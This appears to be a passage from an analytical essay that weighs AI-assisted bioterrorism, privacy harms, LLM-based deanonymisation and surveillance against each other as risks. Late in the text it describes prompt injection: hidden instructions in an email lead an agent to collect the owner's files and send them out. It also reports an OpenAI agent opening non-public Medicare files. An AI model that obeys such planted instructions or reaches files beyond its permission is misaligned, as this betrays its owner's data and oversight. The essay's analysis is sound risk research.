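Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction, from disease or anything else, were one in 10,000 each year, their chance of surviving that long would be around one in ten trillion, so the true yearly risk is probably much lower. Human survival alone may be biased evidence, because only survivors can make this calculation and they will always find a long record of survival. The records of other mammal species don't have this bias, and they show that species commonly last for hundreds of thousands of years or more.

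A disease that kills its hosts very quickly also has less time to spread, some people usually have some resistance, and remote places can close their ports. American Samoa did so in 1918 and had no influenza deaths. Losses within one population can still be enormous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* estimates that five to eight million Aztecs died of smallpox in 1519 and 1520 alone.

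In their conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. This implies a chance of at least 0.2% over twenty-five years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any epidemic in their data, so it deserves much less confidence than their figure for a pandemic like the 1918 flu. A pandemic that killed most people would also not necessarily cause human extinction.

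These arguments don't apply to engineered pandemics. Someone designing a pathogen could try to combine features that are unlikely to evolve together, and people have been able to try this for almost none of the 300,000 years that humans have survived. The best data on pandemic risk are therefore mostly about natural pandemics. AI matters mainly to the risk of engineered pandemics, which are the most likely to threaten human survival and for which there is hardly any data.

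### How AI might change the risk

Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. The cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon.

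AI could give the necessary skill to people who have the motive to start a pandemic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that renting out powerful AI would give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill millions. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had already used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosives. This is evidence that such groups will use AI when it helps them, but not that it helps them with biology, which is much harder to learn than bomb-making.

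Trained scientists might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can spot bad answers and have the skills to act on good ones. Biological design tools are a separate worry. These models learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and they can propose sequences that don't exist in nature. In August, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped design 16 working viruses that infect and kill *E. coli* bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Viruses of this type don't infect people, but the work shows that AI can design a complete, working viral genome.

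Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk today. He expects that this could change as models built for biology improve, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times* summary. These models can be fairly small, so governments that try to limit the danger by monitoring the largest data centres could miss them.

The same research can reduce the risk. Scientists use AI to find drug targets and design vaccines, and public health agencies could use it to spot unusual outbreaks sooner. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab's funding includes £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

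It's hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Defenders have far more money and many more scientists. But a vaccine needs safety trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI can speed up only some of this. If AI cut vaccine design time from a week to an hour, hardly anyone would receive the vaccine sooner. Better detection and faster trials would save much more time.

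### What the experiments found

For years, most of the evidence came from written tests. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists in the original study averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

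Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, slightly better than the experts but much worse than the models alone. A novice using a model may ask the wrong question or reject the right answer, and neither problem shows up when researchers test a model by itself.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience of biology to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting hands-on laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks resembled part of the work of producing a virus. To guard against bias, the researchers had independent judges assess the results and registered their statistical plan before they learned which group was which.

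The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

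This trial is good evidence that AI from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, since about 95% of those who had it failed to complete the basic work. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people in the trial succeeded. By a rough calculation from these counts, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to almost tripling it.

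The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, since none took part, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Whether newer models would do better depends on why the older ones failed. If novices failed because they lacked lab skills, better advice might not help much. But Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later studied the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Developers are more likely to fix bad advice than a lack of lab skills, so the trial's result may not hold for newer models.

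In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI suggests that most attackers would still fail because a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1%. The trial also covered only a small part of the work and used a pathogen simpler than influenza.

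The same multiplication means that small improvements at every step can help an attacker more than a complete solution to one step. If AI raised the chance of success at only one step from 50% to 100%, the overall chance would double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised the chance at every step from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would be 2.8%, more than three times the original 0.8%. That is still low for a single attempt, and the total danger then depends on how many people try.

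### Forecasts and developers' thresholds

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year without further advances in AI, and at 1.5% a year if AI matched a team of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Over twenty-five years, those rates amount to chances of about 7% and 31%.

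Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it. The experts underestimated how quickly the models would improve, but they may have overestimated how much a high test score would help an attacker. A trial that Hong and colleagues finished after the forecasts showed that novices can fail even with a very capable model, so the 1.5% could be too high. It's also a forecast of rare events, and nobody has much of a record of predicting those.

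Developers have set thresholds for biological risk, beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out this risk is a much weaker finding than showing that it exists. The model may be dangerous, or the company's tests may not be good enough to show that the model is safe.

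In the June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This fits the view that skilled people gain more than novices. According to Enikos.gr, Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked several people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, and some of the requests seemed to come from state laboratories. Such laboratories have the staff and equipment that the novices in the trial lacked.

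All of this concerns people misusing AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. For now, biology gives someone who thinks machines will stay under control no reason to change their mind. Davis, who expected people to cause most of the serious harm from AI, would have more reason for concern.

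### The June letter and Gates's comparison

Sixty-nine AI and national security leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote an open letter to Congress in June 2026, according to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted this passage to the White House science office later that month.

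The signatories asked Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and record who bought what, but they didn't ask it to restrict AI models. Many of the largest suppliers already check orders and keep these records voluntarily, but a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. Quartz (2026) reported that opponents of a legal requirement have questioned how anyone would determine which sequences are dangerous. A supporter quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called the pending bill "noncontroversial", though it was moving slowly through Congress.

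Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, also signed the open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). He and his co-author, Arvind Narayanan, prefer defences outside the AI model, and such screening is one of that kind.

Gates made a much stronger claim in his annual letter of January 2026. He wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism*. He was more cautious in the passage on bioterrorism from his August essay on the dangers of AI, quoted by Pringle (2026) in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*. There he warns that AI will make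 a deadly new disease easier to design and that its helpful abilities are hard to separate from its dangerous ones.

Tech Brew reported that week that Gates now thought the risk of bioterrorism was about 50 times higher than the risk of a natural pandemic. The number comes from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he called bioterrorism about 50 times scarier and more likely, according to iProfesional's *Bill Gates advirtió que la IA puede salvar vidas*. That description combines fear with likelihood, so it isn't an estimate that bioterrorism is 50 times as probable.

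Gates's factor of fifty can't be a literal ratio of probabilities if he still believes his January 2025 forecast, because fifty times a 10% to 15% chance is 500% to 750%. Even as a rate of events, it would mean one or two pandemics from bioterrorism every year, and there hasn't been one yet. He might have meant expected harm. If such a pandemic were half as likely as a natural one but a hundred times as deadly, its expected toll would be fifty times as high. A hundred times the toll of COVID-19 would be well over a billion deaths. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing ‘billion deaths’* notes that Gates has talked about a billion deaths as a possible scale of harm, not as a prediction. But he gave no calculation for the factor of fifty, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

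Gates agrees with the sceptics on one point, telling CNN that the real danger at the moment isn't AI getting out of control. He worries about people using it. In a *New York Times* interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that a few people with advanced AI could be enough to develop new pathogens. Unlike the signatories of the June letter, he wants mandatory reviews of AI systems that someone could use to cause a pandemic.

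### Whether the two risks can be separated

Natural pandemics are fairly easy to separate from AI risk, at least as a cause of harm. A machine that escapes human control by means unrelated to biology is also fairly easy to separate from pandemic risk. Engineered pandemics are harder to separate. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, considered them separately from natural pandemics, but their forecasts don't show how many engineered pandemics would happen without AI.

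The same estimates of deaths can make pandemics look plainly worse than AI or nearly tied with it, depending on how we classify pandemics that need AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected deaths over twenty-five years are 40 million from natural pandemics, 10 million from engineered pandemics that would happen anyway, 30 million from engineered pandemics that need AI, and 15 million from everything else that AI might do. Classifying deaths by what kills people gives 80 million for pandemics and 15 million for AI. Classifying them by what made the harm possible moves 30 million deaths from pandemics to AI, so the totals become 50 million and 45 million.

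The comparison depends mainly on how much AI adds to pandemic risk. If the median expert in the 2025 forecasts was right, AI at the level of top virologists would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and four-fifths of the new total would come from AI. If Endy is right about chatbots, and if design tools improve slowly, AI's share would be much smaller and the ranking of pandemics above AI would mostly hold. The laboratory trial supports the lower estimate for novices in 2025, but it provides little evidence about experts in 2030.

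The estimate should also subtract any deaths AI prevents. If better vaccines and earlier detection cut the hypothetical toll from natural pandemics by a quarter, AI would save 10 million lives, and its net effect on pandemics would be 20 million extra deaths instead of 30 million. With larger benefits or a smaller danger, AI could prevent more deaths than it causes. But society could keep most of the benefit while restricting the most dangerous tools to vetted scientists, so the benefit is a poor reason not to reduce the danger.

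A sceptic can accept all this and answer that the remedy is still biosecurity. Hospitals need protective equipment whether a virus comes from an animal, a lab sample or a computer-aided design. Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* also points out that health agencies can't always tell natural outbreaks from man-made ones. Gates himself wants wider monitoring of air, wastewater and blood samples to catch outbreaks early, according to ynet's *ביל גייטס*, an Israeli report on a speech he gave in London. Those measures would be worth having even if AI never helped an attacker.

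This is a strong reply about where to spend money, but biosecurity alone isn't enough. Microsoft researchers used AI to design altered versions of 72 regulated proteins, then ran the DNA sequences through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. NDTV Profit reported that one tool flagged only 23% of them. Suppliers have since improved their tools, but they will have to keep doing so as the AI design models improve.

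The experts in the 2025 forecasts also thought that safeguards could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to about 0.4%. Their package combined mandatory DNA screening with restrictions on the AI models themselves, including keeping the models proprietary and making their safeguards harder to bypass, so adopting all of it means working on AI safety as well as biosecurity. A government can tighten DNA screening even after a dangerous model comes out, but any decision to keep the model proprietary has to come before release, because the government can't recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

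## The case for putting privacy harms first

People who would put privacy first argue that privacy harms are nearly certain, whereas an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic may never happen. A leaked medical record, like an openly released AI model, can't be taken back. Privacy harms also accumulate, because each leak adds to what a stranger can piece together from earlier ones. Most victims had no say in the risk. Patients, for example, don't choose their hospital's billing software. Lawmakers and engineers already know ways to reduce the harm, such as deleting data that a company no longer needs and encrypting what it keeps.

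The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's statement but had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, should be taken seriously without panicking. He agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that more urgent AI risks deserve more weight. They had written that existing systems already cause concentrated harm and that "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" will use AI to undermine freedom. Like Richards and colleagues, Schneier expected plenty of warning before new dangers arrived.

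His view supports only part of the case for putting privacy first. He puts AI's present harms ahead of runaway machines, but he groups AI with pandemics rather than ranking it below them.

### Seven kinds of harm

In *Privacy Harms*, the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022) sort such harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Much of their article is about US courts that dismiss privacy cases because the judges see no harm.

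The physical harms include murder. Liam Youens paid Docusearch, a data broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. Docusearch hired someone to call her and trick her into giving the address, and Youens went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that data brokers must take reasonable care because they can foresee that some customers will be stalkers.

Economic harm is clearest in identity theft, where a thief borrows or spends in someone else's name. Courts are less receptive when a company profits from personal data without taking anyone's money. When American Express cardholders sued over marketing profiles built from their spending, an Illinois court found that they had lost nothing, because the value of the company's marketing lists came from its own sorting.

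The credit agency TransUnion harmed people's reputations by wrongly marking them as potential terrorists. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that most of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit had no concrete injury, since TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to any business. Privacy violations can also cause psychological harm, such as fear. Anti-abortion activists published the personal details of doctors, some of whom were later murdered, and a court sided with the surviving doctors who sued over threats to their safety. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), which collected people's own accounts of privacy incidents, identifies the loss of psychological safety as another privacy harm.

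Autonomy harms restrict or distort people's choices. They include manipulation and chilling effects, where people avoid lawful activities because somebody may be watching. The Open University's *Privacy Harms* gives the example of people who criticise their government less because it monitors their messages. In one real case, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, although reading them was legal.

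Discrimination harms occur when someone uses personal data to treat people unfairly. In 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with letting advertisers hide housing adverts from people based on traits such as race and religion. According to a review of the typology on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars, misuse of data can be particularly harmful to women, sexual minorities and non-white people. Relationship harms damage the trust people need to confide in someone. A hacker who stole the records of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo tried to blackmail thousands of patients with what they had told their therapists.

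Citron and Solove want courts to treat a clear risk as a harm before the worst happens. They criticise a ruling against a man whose credit report wrongly showed a bankruptcy. The court held that he had no damages because he hadn't yet applied for credit. Their argument is persuasive, but it weakens the contrast between privacy harms as certain and AI harms as speculative. Much of the damage from a data breach is also a risk, because criminals may never use a particular stolen card number, although it is a risk with a long record.

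### How much harm there is already

According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 23.9 million Americans aged 16 or over, about one in eleven, were victims of identity theft in 2021, with losses of $16.4 billion. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the country, according to the US health department's breach register.

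Most victims of identity theft aren't ruined. Citron and Solove cite an earlier government survey, covering 2012, in which 36% of victims reported moderate or severe distress, 4% reported significant problems with family or friends, and 1% reported significant problems at work or school. With 24 million victims a year, even 1% is 240,000 people.

Regulators' fines show that governments can act, but fines are a poor measure of harm. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China. Neither case depended on AI, and neither did the Change Healthcare attack, in which criminals used stolen login details to enter a system that lacked a second security check. These figures support the claim that privacy harms are widespread, but they give little indication of how much AI has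 added to them.

### From training data to inference

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. If the collection contains someone's phone number, the model may store it as part of a longer passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers give a model 50 tokens, or word fragments, from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Models memorise some of their training data, but far from all of it. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to produce some memorised text by asking it to repeat a word forever, and the output included real people's contact details.

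Memorisation probably adds less harm than inference, because much of what a model memorises was already public, while inference can reveal private traits that nobody had published. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), researchers had predicted age and gender from writing style for years, but language models made this more accurate and easier to do at scale, and later extended it to images.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, first removed messages in which users stated such facts about themselves, then guessed the facts from the remaining messages. The researchers scored its guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses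 members of a group or wrongly puts people into it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information on country and gender.

The country score is less alarming than it looks, because people wrote in their own languages, and anyone in this sample who wrote in Portuguese was presumably easy to place in Brazil. The model also made systematic mistakes. It mistook half the women for men, often mistook Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, and didn't correctly identify the age of any user over 45. Its explanations showed that it associated technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans. The model exposes users when it guesses correctly, but its mistakes could also subject them to adverts or decisions meant for somebody else.

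Political views can be more dangerous to reveal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, to sort people into Republicans and Democrats from their nonpolitical posts. Combining the model's most confident guesses about each person gave an F1 score of 0.685 for 3,511 Debate.org users and 0.799 for about 2,000 Reddit users, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" helped the model guess. But the Reddit users were popular members of openly partisan forums, so the method would probably do worse on people with mild or mixed views.

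Results for other traits vary widely. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini predicted people's age bracket from only the adverts they had seen. It was right 41% of the time, about twice the 21% from always naming the most common bracket. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one conversation. Personality is much harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' predictions with people's own answers on a personality test. The best model's correlations were close to useless, at 0.05 for being reserved and 0.17 for finding fault with others.

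### Finding the person behind an account

Finding an anonymous writer's name is much harder than guessing that she is a young woman in Lagos. In 2006 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named reviewers on another site. Their method needed structured tables of ratings, so it posed little threat to someone who only wrote forum posts.

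Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system summarises a person's posts into a profile, searches for possible matches, compares the best candidates and names one only if its confidence in the match is high enough. In one test, they used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links from the profiles and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

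A larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, against 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. People who write more are also easier to identify. The researchers split the activity of each of a group of Reddit film fans into two accounts and tried to rejoin them. With 90% of matches correct, they rejoined 3.1% of the pairs that had one film in common and 48.1% of those that had ten or more.

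Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. As far as the researchers could check by hand, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong.

Wrong answers would be a bigger problem in real use. Suppose an employer runs the agent on 1,000 anonymous accounts, of which only 50 contain enough clues to identify anyone. If it performed roughly as it did on Hacker News, finding two-thirds of those 50 but naming the wrong person for 7% of all the accounts, it would expose about 33 people and falsely accuse about 70. A careful attacker could reduce the errors by requiring more certainty, at the expense of identifying fewer people, but a vindictive one might not bother.

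Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited the Netflix problem and gave AI agents very little information about each person. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to people unprompted during harmless tasks. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier work showed such attacks were feasible but did not systematically measure how much web search adds or how well defences work.

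According to Lermen and colleagues, AI mainly makes these attacks cheaper, since a skilled investigator could follow the same clues. The lower cost matters because a stalker with an AI agent may need a few dollars and no accomplice, whereas Youens had to pay a broker that employed someone to trick his victim.

### Faces, files and the limits of known remedies

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Clearview AI built a database of more than 30 billion photographs, largely from the public internet, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match and held him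 for about thirty hours. Better accuracy would reduce such mistakes, but it would also make the software more useful for following people who have done nothing wrong.

AI agents create a different danger because people give them access to email and files. An attacker can send a message containing hidden instructions. When the agent reads the inbox, it may treat those instructions as its owner's, search the files and send what it finds to an outside address. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no affected customers. An agent can also open files it shouldn't without any attacker, as an OpenAI agent did with non-public Medicare files.

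This complicates the claim that known remedies work. Encryption, deletion and two-factor authentication would prevent many ordinary breaches, but removing names from text does much less against a model that can work out who wrote it. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective defence for tables of personal data has been not to release them, but an online forum can't stop publishing its members' posts. Users can remove identifying details from their own messages, though *Beyond PII* reports that they often find this too tedious to do properly.

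Limits on collecting and using data look more promising. A company can't leak chat logs it deleted after a month, and a law can forbid advertisers from targeting people by religion even if religion is easy to infer. However, regulators need to be able to enforce such laws against the company. Clearview has no office in the European Union and called its Dutch fine unenforceable.

### Grave but bounded

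The main objection is that there is a limit to how bad these harms can get, however common they are. A breach doesn't spread from person to person like a virus, and most victims recover.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the worst possible disaster matters. Suppose each of the 24 million Americans who suffer identity theft in a year loses the equivalent of one day of healthy life. (This figure is invented, and a reader may prefer a week.) Over twenty-five years, the loss adds up to about 1.6 million years of life, or roughly 41,000 deaths if each death is counted as forty lost years. Identity theft would then be worse than a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. But if the disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, the expected toll rises to about eight million, far more than that of identity theft even if the worldwide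 total were twenty times the American one.

So everyday privacy harms can outweigh a catastrophe at the lower threshold, but probably not one at the higher threshold unless that catastrophe is very unlikely. People who claim that privacy is the larger risk need to point to a worse outcome than identity theft.

### Surveillance and lasting authoritarian rule

Privacy harms include a government watching its citizens so closely that nobody can organise against it. A dictator needs to know who his opponents are before they act together. Secret police used to need thousands of people to listen to calls and read letters, and those people could leak, refuse orders or change sides. Software that reads every message and follows every face needs far fewer people. If it worked well enough, a bad government might last much longer than past governments have. A bad government that lasted permanently would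 count as an existential catastrophe.

Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, shows how far a state can already take surveillance. Police there combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch examined the police app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. According to a leaked government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of those people to what the government calls education and training centres. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies.

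Much of this didn't require advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found simple rules in the app, such as flagging a driver who isn't the car's registered owner, and the system relied on large numbers of police to collect data and knock on doors. More capable AI would presumably make the same control cheaper.

Some statistical evidence also suggests that surveillance helps governments keep control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues studied protests and police purchases across China. Local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later protests. This is good evidence that surveillance suppresses protest for a time, but it covers only a few years in one country.

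History gives several reasons to doubt that the effect would be permanent. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and the government still fell in 1989. China's surveillance cameras didn't prevent the November 2022 protests against COVID-19 restrictions, although police used phone data to find some of the protesters. Dictators also face more danger from insiders than from protesters. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them. A ruler can spy on his generals too, but whoever runs the surveillance system then becomes a threat to him.

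Surveillance clearly makes repression easier and may prolong it by years. The fear that it could make a dictatorship permanent is reasonable but has very little evidence behind it, much like the fear of losing control of AI. MIT reports that the Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 5% for every risk on their list, including loss of privacy, even with efforts to reduce the risk.

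The worst privacy outcome, a state that understands every conversation, is also weak evidence that privacy is a larger danger than advanced AI, because the state would need very capable AI to do it. That makes it an AI risk as well, like a pandemic that someone designs with AI. Someone who worries about permanent surveillance therefore has a reason to worry about advanced AI, whoever controls it.

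### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ng's complaint that speculative dangers distract regulators from data privacy is common. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues explain that this distraction might happen because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole field can settle on one subject. Rules against a rogue machine could also get in the way of other aims. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, might make it harder to inspect them or prevent monopolies.

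*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect public opinion, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated different risks.

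On a five-point scale, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group in the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

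One result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a change of +0.11, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second study was therefore probably also chance, or at least too small and unreliable to show that such distraction is general.

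*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines once is quite unlike years of news coverage. Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas legislators can't take up every bill. The study is only indirect evidence about privacy, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi report as people's main concerns are ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

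Evidence on money and politics is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the distraction claim largely unsupported, because searches for AI ethics held steady or grew and organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued during the surge of interest in extinction, dealt with privacy as well as dangerous models. But interest in everything about AI was growing then, so these trends can't rule out that privacy would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

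Warnings about extinction may not attract enough lasting support to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained public action, and that messages about nearer harms such as lost jobs raise more concern. But ministers and funders, who decide where the money goes, may respond differently from the public.

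Preventing pandemics and protecting privacy conflict over monitoring. An AI company that wants to catch someone designing a pathogen has to scan its users' conversations, including those about an illness or a divorce. It can limit the loss of privacy by searching only for dangerous biology, restricting who may read flagged chats, and deleting the rest quickly. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how much danger the monitoring prevents.

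## The response from those who give more weight to rare catastrophes

An AI company that scans its users' chats for signs of bioterrorism causes a small, certain loss of privacy to prevent something that will probably never happen. People who give more weight to rare catastrophes think this can still be a good trade, and they usually defend it by comparing expected harm. For harms h₁, h₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

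expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Intuition is a poor guide to such calculations because a 0.1% chance and a 0.001% chance both feel like almost nothing, even though the first is a hundred times as large.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected toll is 0.02 × 20 million = 400,000 deaths a year, or 10 million over twenty-five years. An event that killed all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would have the same expected toll if its chance over those twenty-five years were 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.12% (one in 820).

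This calculation counts only people now alive and treats every death as equally bad. By this measure, anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 above 0.12% should rank AI above the pandemic. Nilsson's estimate of 0.01% for the whole century gives 820,000 expected deaths, so he could consistently rank AI below the pandemic. But a half per cent chance of extinction, which someone might dismiss as small, implies four times as many expected deaths as the pandemic.

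The break-even point would fall to 0.03% if the pandemic killed 5 million people. For an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the break-even point in the original example would be 1.2%, ten times the figure for extinction.

### Why the last one per cent might matter most

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

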